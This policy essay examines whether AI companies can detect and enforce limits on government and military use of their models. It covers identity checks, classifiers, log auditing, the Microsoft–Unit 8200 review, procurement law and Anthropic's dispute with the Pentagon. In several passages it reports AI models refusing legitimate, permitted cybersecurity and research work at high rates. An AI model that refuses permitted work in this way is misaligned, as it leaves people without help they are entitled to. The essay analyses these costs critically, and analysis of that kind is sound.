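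Checking identity can greatly reduce the share of users who mean harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose one in ten people who want help writing attack code is a criminal and the rest are professionals. If 90% of the professionals but only 1% of the criminals can pass the checks, about one in 800 of those who pass would be a criminal. An attacker might still steal a verified user's account, so both companies also impose rules on how people sign in. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that its checks will not prevent all misuse.

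### What mistakes cost honest users

Many cybersecurity defenders have found that leading AI models refuse their requests at a high rate, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A defender may need to write an attack to find out whether a weakness is real. If the model refuses, she has to write it by hand while criminals look for the same weakness.

Verified users can still be refused help with legitimate work. OpenAI tested how often its models completed advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for verified users in the Blue tier, while the specialized model in the Red tier completed 95.0%. OpenAI deliberately reserves some advanced work for Red, so these figures are not error rates. But a Blue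 user with permission to do this work would get hardly more help than an ordinary user. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* also says that the general model can still refuse some dual-use requests from Blue users.

Anthropic warns approved users that they may still get refusals for permitted work. Its Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense tier, however skilled they are. Biologists may have similar problems, because Anthropic has tightened its limits on research that could also help someone make a weapon, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO.

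A less abrupt refusal can reduce users' frustration. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 people rated a chatbot's answers to several questions after being given a harmless or malicious motive for asking each one. The motive barely affected their ratings. Giving general information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Such an answer might satisfy someone curious about explosives, but it would not help a defender who needs working code.

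Detection also reduces users' privacy. Investigators who look for patterns must keep conversations and sometimes read them, including those of people who did nothing wrong. Verification requires users to provide identity documents and details about their employers. Anthropic generally requires members of its program to let it retain their data, but exempts some organizations when they use the program for internal work. The exemption protects those organizations' secrets, but investigators then have no stored conversations to review if they become suspicious later.

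The Pentagon has strong reasons to resist both wrongful refusals, which could delay an urgent search for couriers, and the storage of its queries, which could reveal whom the military is looking for.

### An official with a lawful job and an unlawful aim

Identity checks are least useful against officials who misuse their positions. An analyst looking for couriers and one tracking Americans can have the same employer, clearance and assignment, in which case both would pass. The checks could still keep out an impostor or an agency that the contract excludes.

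Many of the account signals would also disappear, because the analyst has no need for a false identity, a VPN or a group of linked accounts. Her unusual volume of searches may be part of her job. In Anthropic's surveillance cases, the users' conversations made their purpose clear, and the company often then had to work out who they were. OpenAI would know who the analyst worked for but would have to work out her purpose.

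Users' requests are still useful evidence of intent if the provider can see them. The Chinese and Iranian cases are the closest published parallels because many of those users were doing official work. One user linked to the Chinese police obtained guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", including coercive questioning. An American analyst might reveal her intent in the same way, by asking for a list of protesters or a daily report on an American organization.

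But Anthropic's rule was easier to apply because its usage policy prohibits surveilling and profiling people without their consent, so investigators did not need to decide whether a government had a lawful reason to do so. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon permits lawful intelligence work, so the same daily report might be evidence of a breach if its purpose was to watch the American organization, or permitted if the analyst was studying foreign attempts to influence it.

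In one case, the evidence did suggest that the user wanted to avoid the law. A consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, used Claude to build a platform to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. Anthropic found that the consultant had asked Claude to remove the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that wrote intelligence reports on individual phone numbers. That request was much better evidence of intent than an ordinary search for a number, because an honest engineer would seldom have a reason to make it. Anthropic banned the consultant's account too late to stop the platform, which runs on local computers using other AI models.

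A provider could look for similar evidence at the Pentagon, such as a request to delete the record of a search, but it would need to know which safeguards the analyst was supposed to follow.

Requiring a government red team to get approval for every test may be more useful than the identity checks. An intelligence unit could also require a named official to approve each search that is likely to reveal Americans' movements, and the provider or an auditor could compare the approval with the search. This would expose an analyst acting alone who searched for people outside her assignment. It would be much less effective if the official approving the searches were the one who wanted to track Americans.

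## What a company can see inside a government deployment

An analyst's later queries may reveal a purpose that her first one hid, but a provider can use them as evidence only if it can read them. The sceptic's third premise is that it often cannot. To decide whether the analyst in the phone-data case broke OpenAI's clause, a provider would need:

- her queries, including whatever she typed after getting the list of 2,000 phones
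- the data, or at least the seller's description of it, to find out that some of the phones belong to Americans
- a record of what she did with the answers, such as which travel histories she opened and whom she sent them to
- a reviewer with a security clearance who knows enough about her unit's work to judge the rest

What the reviewer knows matters as much as what the records contain. An analyst who follows one phone to a house in Ohio every night seems to be tracking an American. To see otherwise, the reviewer would have to know that the phone's owner is a foreign spy living there under a false name, and that fact is probably secret.

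Company statements and press reports suggest that providers differ greatly in what they can see. The last row of the table concerns a cloud service that Microsoft sold to Israel's military.

| Arrangement | Queries | Data | Use of the answers | Cleared reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cloud service for the Pentagon | Probably, since it runs the safety software | Only what reaches its system | Only follow-up requests | Yes, with unknown access |
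| Google on classified networks | No | No | No | Unknown |
| Anthropic on classified networks | No | No | No | Unknown |
| Microsoft's cloud for Israel's military | Did not look | Stored it but did not open it | No | None who read the content |

### Providers that cannot look

Anthropic told a federal appeals court on 22 April 2026 that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deploys them and no "kill switch" to turn them off, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage a government system, so Anthropic had a reason to stress that it could not interfere.

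According to S&P Global, when Anthropic's lawyer told a trial judge that the company could not alter Claude after deployment, the government's lawyer did not dispute it but argued that Anthropic might tamper with future software updates. The government's incentive was the opposite of Anthropic's, so its response is better evidence than the company's own claim.

A provider that cannot see how a government uses its model can ask, but the question may annoy the customer. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, an unnamed official said that Anthropic had asked whether the raid used its software and that this caused "real concerns" at the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026). SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that an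 Anthropic employee asked someone at Palantir, the contractor through which the Pentagon used Claude. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with Palantir beyond routine technical matters.

The dispute is also a warning to providers that can see inside a deployment. OpenAI says it runs and updates the safety software around its models, which would give it more control than Anthropic says it had. If OpenAI's account is right, the Pentagon has accepted this arrangement, but it might treat the same access as a threat once OpenAI used it to question a military unit's work.

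### OpenAI's safeguards

OpenAI announced that it could "independently verify" the Pentagon's compliance, but Fortune (2026) reported that the company would rely partly on technical systems it "plans to build". In its post describing the agreement, OpenAI lists cloud-only operation, classifiers, cleared staff and control over its safety systems.

The Pentagon may use the models only through the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI presents this mainly as a barrier to autonomous weapons. The restriction does little to prevent surveillance, because an analyst can search location data from her desk. But her requests pass through servers where OpenAI's safety software runs, so the company could in principle see her ask for suspicious travel and then ask which phones spend their nights in the United States.

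OpenAI might never see most of the data. Location records for a million phones are probably too large for a model to read at once, so the system would more likely write a database query that runs on the Pentagon's computers. OpenAI's servers would handle her request, the query and whatever results came back. If the results contained only device numbers and coordinates, they would not label the 20 Americans as American, although OpenAI could guess from where each phone was at night. OpenAI would not see what she did with the list after she copied it into a spreadsheet.

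The announcement also doesn't identify who owns the data centers or who may read stored conversations. A server can process a query without any OpenAI employee having permission to see it.

A classifier is a program that sorts requests or answers into categories, such as "probably tracking an American", so that the system can block them or alert someone. It would probably catch a request that openly asked to track Americans, but not one worded neutrally. One that checked answers could flag travel histories centered on American homes, but it would flag them whether the analyst was trying to find couriers or track Americans.

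OpenAI can update its classifiers when users find wording that avoids them. But engineers usually improve a classifier by studying its mistakes, and on this system the mistakes would often be classified information. The announcement doesn't say who receives alerts. If they go only to the Pentagon, OpenAI could run the monitoring software without learning about a breach.

Cleared staff are the safeguard most likely to produce direct evidence of a user's purpose. An engineer who helps the analyst's unit set up its searches may hear why the unit wants to run them. Contract documents that The Intercept obtained provide for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations around the world.

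But these engineers are there to help government employees use the system, and a unit that wanted to hide something could keep them out of the room. Even with the right clearance, an engineer may see classified information only if she needs it for her work, and the government decides whether she does. If she did learn of a breach, she could not describe the classified details to OpenAI's executives or lawyers unless they had the necessary clearance and access. OpenAI also promises to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop" and says they will help improve its systems over time. That could mean testing the model without reviewing anyone's searches.

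Control over the safety systems helps OpenAI block uses more than it helps OpenAI learn about them. OpenAI could block requests for the travel histories of phones that appear to be American, whatever the analyst's purpose. Repeated attempts to get around the block might then be evidence of intent, if OpenAI could read the record of them.

Google has less control because it reportedly must help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. If a filter blocked the analyst's search, the Pentagon could ask Google to loosen the filter. Google would then know which filter the Pentagon wanted changed, but it could not verify the reason. The Pentagon might say that the filter kept blocking searches for foreign couriers, and Google could not confirm this because it cannot see the searches.

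### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft found evidence of prohibited surveillance by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit whose work resembles the NSA's. Microsoft did this without reading the unit's data. In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, had met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to discuss using Azure, the company's cloud service.

On 6 August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The magazine investigated the story with The Guardian and the Israeli news site Local Call. They interviewed 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian obtained internal Microsoft documents.

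These suggested that Israel's military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the military had used the unit's recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

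Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, the company announced that it had reviewed its work for Israel's defense ministry and found no breach (Microsoft, 2025). Its own staff and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and examined documents. Microsoft cautioned that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds. Those limits do not explain why the review missed the recordings, which were reportedly on Microsoft's servers.

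Some employees may have had a good idea of what the unit was storing. A leaked document described daily contact between Microsoft and the unit, and an intelligence source said some of the Microsoft engineers had served in it. Another source said nobody was supposed to tell executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary exactly what the files were, but that "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". The executives knew that the files were audio and that the unit had run out of space. Microsoft replied that it had never known about the surveillance and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity.

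Nine days after the article appeared, Microsoft announced a second review, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the reviewers had examined Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but had not opened the ministry's content. The records had so far supported parts of the article, including evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

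Microsoft disabled specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft also gave the ministry a chance to show that its use had complied with the terms. The summary reported in 2026 that Covington's findings had not changed.

### Why Microsoft found the breach

Microsoft needed outside help, and Smith thanked The Guardian because some of the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments prevented it from accessing. Both reviews relied on employees and documents inside Microsoft, but the second began with an allegation about a specific unit, type of file and use, so the reviewers could look for matching storage bills and messages. A precise tip would help a provider investigating the Pentagon just as much, but anyone who leaked classified information to supply one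 would risk prison.

The size of the project also helped, because storing millions of phone calls generates large bills and requires engineers, and both leave business records. In the phone-data case, OpenAI's bills might show that someone had run a large job, but not that she was looking for Americans. An analyst who tracked one American would hardly affect the bill.

Microsoft also did not have to prove intent, because its terms prohibited the use of its services for mass surveillance of civilians. The unit could be in breach even if it was truthfully trying to stop attacks. A ban on intentional surveillance might have covered the project too, since an officer who served under Sariel described Sariel's solution as "tracking everyone, all the time". But the officer was a source inside Israeli intelligence, and Microsoft would have struggled to establish the same aim from its storage bills.

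Microsoft also did not establish what was in the recordings. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) criticizes the review for leaving this unanswered. A company can withdraw a service on weaker evidence than a court would require, and Microsoft did so after finding support for only "elements" of the reporting. The surveillance may have continued elsewhere, because The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud.

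Microsoft's experience suggests a problem with OpenAI's reliance on cleared engineers. The Decoder, citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, reports that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's activities. According to The Guardian, the company also examined whether employees in Israel felt divided loyalties. People who work closely with a secretive customer may learn what it is doing, but they may also sympathize with it or be forbidden to report what they learn.

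Microsoft has since promised to review how it manages employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States. It has also added a way for staff to report suspected misuse anonymously. A similar channel could help OpenAI's engineers, as long as someone with the right clearance received their reports.

### The contract papers

The public cannot tell how far OpenAI's access extends, because the terms that might show this are secret. The papers that The Intercept reported on in September 2026 came from a Freedom of Information Act request that covered only final, signed documents.

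The disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" appears in P00003, an update to OpenAI's 2025 contract, as part of the definition of the "OpenAI Mission Models" that the company was to supply for national security work. The document had no marking suggesting it was a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

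OpenAI's spokesman, Nate Evans, told The Intercept that the company had never agreed to the wording about refusals. He said the Pentagon had proposed it in an earlier draft and removed it after OpenAI objected. The Justice Department lawyer had confirmed that the document was the signed version. Within hours, after the reporters contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

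Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested there might be "wires crossing" between the released papers and the real contract. He promised a full account of the error but stopped answering when The Intercept followed up. Days later the Justice Department lawyer said the document was not the final version and the government would provide the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesman added that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. No corrected version appears to have been released publicly by early December 2026.

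The denials may well be accurate. Both parties have made them on the record, and Evans's explanation fits an ordinary negotiation in which one side proposes wording and the other strikes it out. But that explanation is harder to reconcile with the lawyer's confirmation and with a request that excluded drafts. The version dated 27 February does not resolve the conflict, because the government blacked out everything in the section on mission models except the heading.

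A system could answer nearly every request and still flag suspicious ones for review, so knowing whether the phrase "minimal refusal" survived would not settle how closely OpenAI monitors the Pentagon. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the phrase probably means few or no safeguards. However, a military model has to answer some questions that a public chatbot should refuse, such as how to choose targets for an airstrike.

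The blacked-out "System Oversight" section might explain who reviews requests. The Intercept found no such section in the papers on Google or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its absence is only weak evidence that those companies have no oversight, because the government had not yet released the papers on their classified deployments.

Contracts that the government discloses can also escape notice. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million deal with the military's cyberwarfare command that was active when OpenAI announced its surveillance limits in March. Readers need a government login to see the disclosure.

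A company and its customer can verify a restriction without telling the public how. But outsiders who cannot find out what the contract requires have little reason to trust either party's assurance that the other is complying.

### Logs, auditors and inspectors general

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argues in *What exactly does "all lawful use" of AI mean?* (2026) that companies' "red lines" matter only if enforceable technical and contractual safeguards support them. One possible safeguard is a tamper-evident log, which would let the Pentagon keep its queries secret but make the record of them hard to alter.

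The system would save each query and its results, then calculate a short code from that record and the code before it. Changing even one letter of a record would change its code. If an official deleted query 500, the codes for all later queries would no longer match. An official who controlled the whole log could recalculate all the codes, so the Pentagon would also have to send the latest code to an outsider, such as OpenAI, every day. The code would not reveal what anyone had searched for. In a later dispute, an auditor could recalculate the code from the stored records and check that it matched the one the outsider had received.

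Such a log would prove only acts that the system recorded. It would not have exposed the FBI's filter for reading Americans' messages, because that tool kept no record of its use. The analyst could also enter a false reason for her search, and the log would preserve it. Even a false entry might help an investigator, who could compare her stated reason with what she searched for next and be confident that nobody had rewritten either.

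Independent auditors with clearances could look beyond the log by checking the seller's description of the data, reading the unit's orders and asking the analyst's colleagues whether anyone was really looking for couriers. This would give them indirect evidence of purpose, similar to what a court gets. In-person visits can also reveal things that no log contains, as happened with the FBI's filter.

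Auditors could protect secrets by telling OpenAI only whether they had found a breach. OpenAI would then have to trust them, so it would matter who chose them. Microsoft selected its own law firm and ruled out access to the customer's content. A September 2026 FAS policy memo proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, help fund them, and assign them to audits neutrally. The proposal concerns AI auditing in general, and auditors of military systems would also need the Pentagon's consent to see its secrets.

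Auditors would also need a definition of the forbidden use. If the contract doesn't say whether "intentionally" covers surveillance that the user foresaw but did not aim for, two auditors could agree on everything the analyst did and wanted, and still disagree about whether she breached the contract. General government rules may not help much. A Brennan Center report on the business of military AI calls the Biden administration's rules on AI risk inadequate and warns that the Trump administration may weaken them further.

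The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can demand the department's records and question its employees under oath, so that office is better placed than OpenAI to prove a user's purpose. If a supervisor divided a search among employees to hide her interest in Americans, investigators could read her emails and interview each person who worked on it.

An inspector general reports to the head of the department and to Congress, and has no general duty to tell a supplier about a breach. The Secretary of Defense can halt an investigation that involves intelligence or operational plans if he decides national security requires it, although Congress must receive notice. The president can also remove an inspector general. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general along with more than a dozen others.

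## What a company or a citizen can do about a breach

A provider with good evidence of a breach can close an ordinary user's account, so the sceptic's fourth premise, that providers have no workable remedy, is too strong for those users. It is less clear that a provider could win in court, and a government customer is harder to drop than a member of the public.

### Ordinary users

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, report that people regularly break AI companies' terms, but that no maker of AI models had sought damages or an injunction (a court order to stop). The only way the companies had enforced the terms was by suspending some accounts. Legal fees do not explain this well, since some of these companies are among the largest in the world. Henderson and Lemley suspect that the companies have a weak legal case.

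AI companies may not own what they are trying to control through their terms of use. A film studio can set conditions on copying its film because copying without permission infringes its copyright. An AI company probably has no copyright in what its model writes. It may also have none in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Someone who breaks the terms may therefore not infringe any copyright, and the company would have to rely on contract law.

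Contract law does not always let a company enforce its terms. Under a doctrine called copyright preemption, courts in some parts of the United States will not enforce a term that forbids copying material that copyright law leaves free to copy. Some users may never have formed a valid contract with the company. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so if a user posts a model's answers online, the contract does not restrict what a stranger does with them. Federal laws against hacking and against breaking digital locks offer only limited help.

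Companies that release image generators for anyone to download almost always prohibit sexual images of real people made without their consent. Users made them anyway, and Henderson and Lemley found no case in which a company sued over it. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that misused such models. Henderson and Lemley prefer this approach. They would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI are unlawful than have courts enforce rules that companies write.

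In December 2024, Microsoft brought a suit that comes close to the missing test case. The group it sued had used stolen customer keys to reach OpenAI's image model on Microsoft's cloud and make prohibited images, and a federal court in Virginia let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. But Microsoft based its claims mainly on laws against hacking, racketeering and similar wrongs. The stolen keys made its case much easier than one against a paying customer who had only ignored the terms.

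Most of these doubts do not apply to the Pentagon. It negotiated and signed its agreement with OpenAI, so its consent is clear. Copyright preemption limits claims under state law, while federal law governs most contracts with the federal government. But special rules would restrict what OpenAI, as a government supplier, could do about a breach.

### Why a government supplier usually cannot walk away

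In an ordinary business contract, a serious breach by one side lets the other stop performing. OpenAI seemed to have this in mind when it announced that it could terminate "as with any contract". But a standard federal procurement contract requires the supplier to keep working until the two sides resolve their dispute. The government can end the contract whenever it chooses, usually by paying for the work done so far. A supplier that stops work risks termination for default, and the government can then charge it the extra cost of a replacement.

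A supplier can stop performing if the government's breach is so serious that it defeats the point of the contract, such as a long failure to pay. If the supplier stops and turns out to be wrong about the breach, it is itself in breach. The General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, has stricter standard terms for commercial software. A supplier that thinks an agency has broken a license must file a claim and keep providing the software while the claim is pending.

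The Contract Disputes Act of 1978 sets out how such a claim proceeds:

1. The supplier sends a written claim to the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract for the department.
2. If the claim is for more than $100,000, the officer has 60 days to decide it or to say when a decision will come.
3. The supplier can appeal to a board of specialist judges within 90 days, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within a year.
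4. The losing side can take the case to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit.

The department that the supplier is accusing therefore makes the first decision. The usual remedy is money, which would not help OpenAI much. If an analyst read 20 Americans' travel histories, the harm would fall on those Americans, and OpenAI would struggle to show any loss of its own.

The Act also lets a supplier ask for an interpretation of the contract. OpenAI could ask whether "intentionally" covers surveillance that a user foresees but does not want, without proving what any analyst was thinking. The company would probably need a real disagreement with the Pentagon first, since judges seldom answer hypothetical questions.

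OpenAI may also be exempt from these rules. Congress lets the Pentagon sign "other transaction" agreements for research and prototypes, which are exempt from most procurement law, including the Contract Disputes Act. The two sides write their own terms on disputes and termination. The Pentagon described its $200 million deal with OpenAI as such an agreement when it announced the deal in June 2025, and the contract papers The Intercept obtained include updates to it. OpenAI could therefore have negotiated a right to leave that an ordinary contractor would lack. The excerpts OpenAI has published do not include such a right, so its statement may be correct, but outsiders cannot check it.

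### The cost of being wrong

Suppose OpenAI cut off the analyst's unit and the Pentagon demanded damages. OpenAI would have to prove the breach to excuse its own refusal to provide the service. If the contract banned any analysis of purchased location data, a record of the search might be enough. But the actual ban covers only intentional surveillance, so OpenAI would also need evidence of what the analyst was trying to do, such as her orders, her emails and her colleagues' testimony, much of which would be classified.

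In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), secrecy made a contract dispute impossible to decide, so the Supreme Court unanimously left both sides where they had been on the day the lawsuit began. The Navy had canceled a contract for a stealth aircraft, the A-12, in 1991 because the work was late, and demanded that the two manufacturers return about $1.35 billion. The manufacturers said the government had caused the delay by withholding what it knew about stealth technology, but no court could examine that defense without exposing military secrets. Under the ruling, the Navy could not recover its payments and the manufacturers could not collect the $1.2 billion they claimed.

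That rule could help a provider that had already stopped work. If OpenAI had enough usable evidence to make its defense plausible, but secrecy prevented it from proving that defense, the Pentagon might be unable to collect damages. But the provider would have to take the risk of stopping work before knowing how a court would rule. The A-12 dispute ended in a 2014 settlement, 23 years after the cancellation.

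An invented example shows how much the intent qualifier could matter. Suppose a lawsuit costs the provider $5 million, plus another $60 million if it loses. Its lawyers think it would have an 80% chance of winning under a ban on the act itself, but only 30% if it has to prove intent.

| | Ban on the act (80% chance of winning) | Ban on intentional use (30% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal costs | $5 million | $5 million |
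| Expected damages | 20% of $60 million = $12 million | 70% of $60 million = $42 million |
| Expected cost of acting | $17 million | $47 million |

Suppose stopping the breach is worth $30 million to the company, because employees and customers would leave if they learned it had done nothing. It would act under the first contract but not under the second. With these figures, it would need at least a 58% chance of winning to justify acting, so a qualifier can deter a provider from acting even if it might well win.

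The result changes again if the customer may retaliate. A 5% chance of a blacklisting that costs $2 billion adds $100 million to both columns, and the provider would then do nothing under either contract. Anthropic's experience suggests that a $2 billion loss is realistic, since it gave a court evidence of possible contract cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

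### What refusal cost Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall it told the company to remove all its restrictions on military use and allow Claude "for all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. One of its worries about surveillance was that Claude might be "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A ban that covered only intentional surveillance would not apply to that extra collection.

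On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on the 27th to accept, and said he would designate it a supply chain risk if it refused. He also raised the possibility of compelling it to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private companies to serve national defense. Anthropic refused on the 26th. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, including work unrelated to the military, and formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March.

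Anthropic had declined to sign a new term and had not accused the Pentagon of breaking a contract, so its treatment is only indirect evidence of what would happen to a provider that enforced an existing term. The Pentagon's written justification is closer evidence, because it relied partly on the reported question about Claude's role in the Maduro raid, which the Pentagon said "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives this account, quoting the appeals court's opinion. If the account is accurate, a provider can suffer merely for asking how a customer used its system.

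Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism, had given it no fair chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a procurement law meant for threats such as sabotage. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo written after two of the three measures it was supposed to justify. Officials had also kept negotiating with Anthropic after blacklisting it, writing "we are very close here", which was hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

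Lin distinguished between choosing a supplier and punishing one. The Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it move to another. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), her final order let the Pentagon switch suppliers but struck down the designation and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. A provider that insists on its terms can therefore lose the customer even if it has a strong case.

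Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy elsewhere, but a weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

### The second ruling

A month later, on 25 September, Anthropic lost its other case. The federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 supply chain law that defines risk more broadly. The majority accepted that Anthropic restricted Claude with "noble intentions" but held that the legal test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion. The Pentagon can therefore exclude a supplier without proving a bad motive, while OpenAI would have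 to prove an analyst's intentions to show that she had broken its clause.

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it was punishing criticism, which the First Amendment protects. The majority in Washington thought the government had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. On that view, the First Amendment would offer little help to a provider that enforced its restrictions, even if the provider had the right to criticize the Pentagon in public.

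Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI is one of the companies in that position.

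Neither case is necessarily over. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the court will agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending in November. In the San Francisco case, Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reported that the government had appealed Lin's preliminary order of March. Her August ruling was still in effect when the Washington court decided its case.

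A company can suffer commercially while the appeals continue. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warned investors in October that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

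But the dispute did not ruin Anthropic. That warning appeared in the prospectus for its stock market listing, and by August the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work. A smaller company that depended on military contracts might not have survived long enough to get a judgment.

### Why the people in the data can rarely sue

The 20 Americans on the analyst's list have a stronger interest in stopping her than OpenAI does. But to sue in federal court, they must have standing, which means showing that the defendant has injured them or is about to. This is very hard to show when the surveillance is secret.

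In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. They often spoke with foreigners whom the government was likely to target, and some had begun flying abroad to talk in person. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that they lacked standing because their injury was not "certainly impending". They could only guess that the government would target their contacts, use Section 702 to do so, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in the collection, and pick up the plaintiffs' own messages. The Court also held that they could not create standing by spending money to avoid surveillance they could not prove. Justice Breyer wrote in dissent that the interception was as likely as most future events that people take for granted.

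The phone customers in *ACLU v. Clapper* got further two years later because a leaked court order showed that the NSA was collecting their records. An American in the phone-data case would need a similar leak, because neither the seller nor the Pentagon has any reason to tell her that her phone was in the file. If she knew that, she could show that the system had analyzed her movements.

The majority in *Amnesty International* said that someone could still challenge the program, because the government must notify people before using evidence from it against them in court. But the Justice Department had not been giving that notice to defendants in Section 702 cases. Agron Hasbajrami received his in 2014, after he had pleaded guilty and gone to prison. The notice requirement also covers only evidence from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, so it would not apply to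 location data that the Pentagon had bought.

A plaintiff who establishes standing may still lose because of the state secrets privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence if disclosing it would endanger national security. The Supreme Court established the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three widows of civilians killed in the crash of a military aircraft had asked for the Air Force's accident report. The Court let the government keep it secret without any judge having read it. The report, which became public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment on board.

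The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, faced both obstacles when it challenged part of the NSA's Section 702 collection. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted that the foundation had enough evidence of standing to go to trial, but dismissed the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

An American whose information is in the data might instead try to enforce OpenAI's contract, since its surveillance clause seems meant to protect people like her. Courts let outsiders enforce a government contract only if the parties intended it to benefit those outsiders directly. They rarely find that a promise to protect the general public meets this test. She would also need to know what the rest of the contract says.

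### Pressure outside the courts

Employees and customers have changed a restriction faster than any lawsuit could. OpenAI added its surveillance sentences within days of the protests and the boycott. Employee pressure also worked at Google in 2018, when thousands signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage, and the company decided not to renew its contract. But in 2026 Google signed its classified deal despite the letter from more than 600 employees. By then the Pentagon had several other suppliers, so one company's refusal would have mattered less to it.

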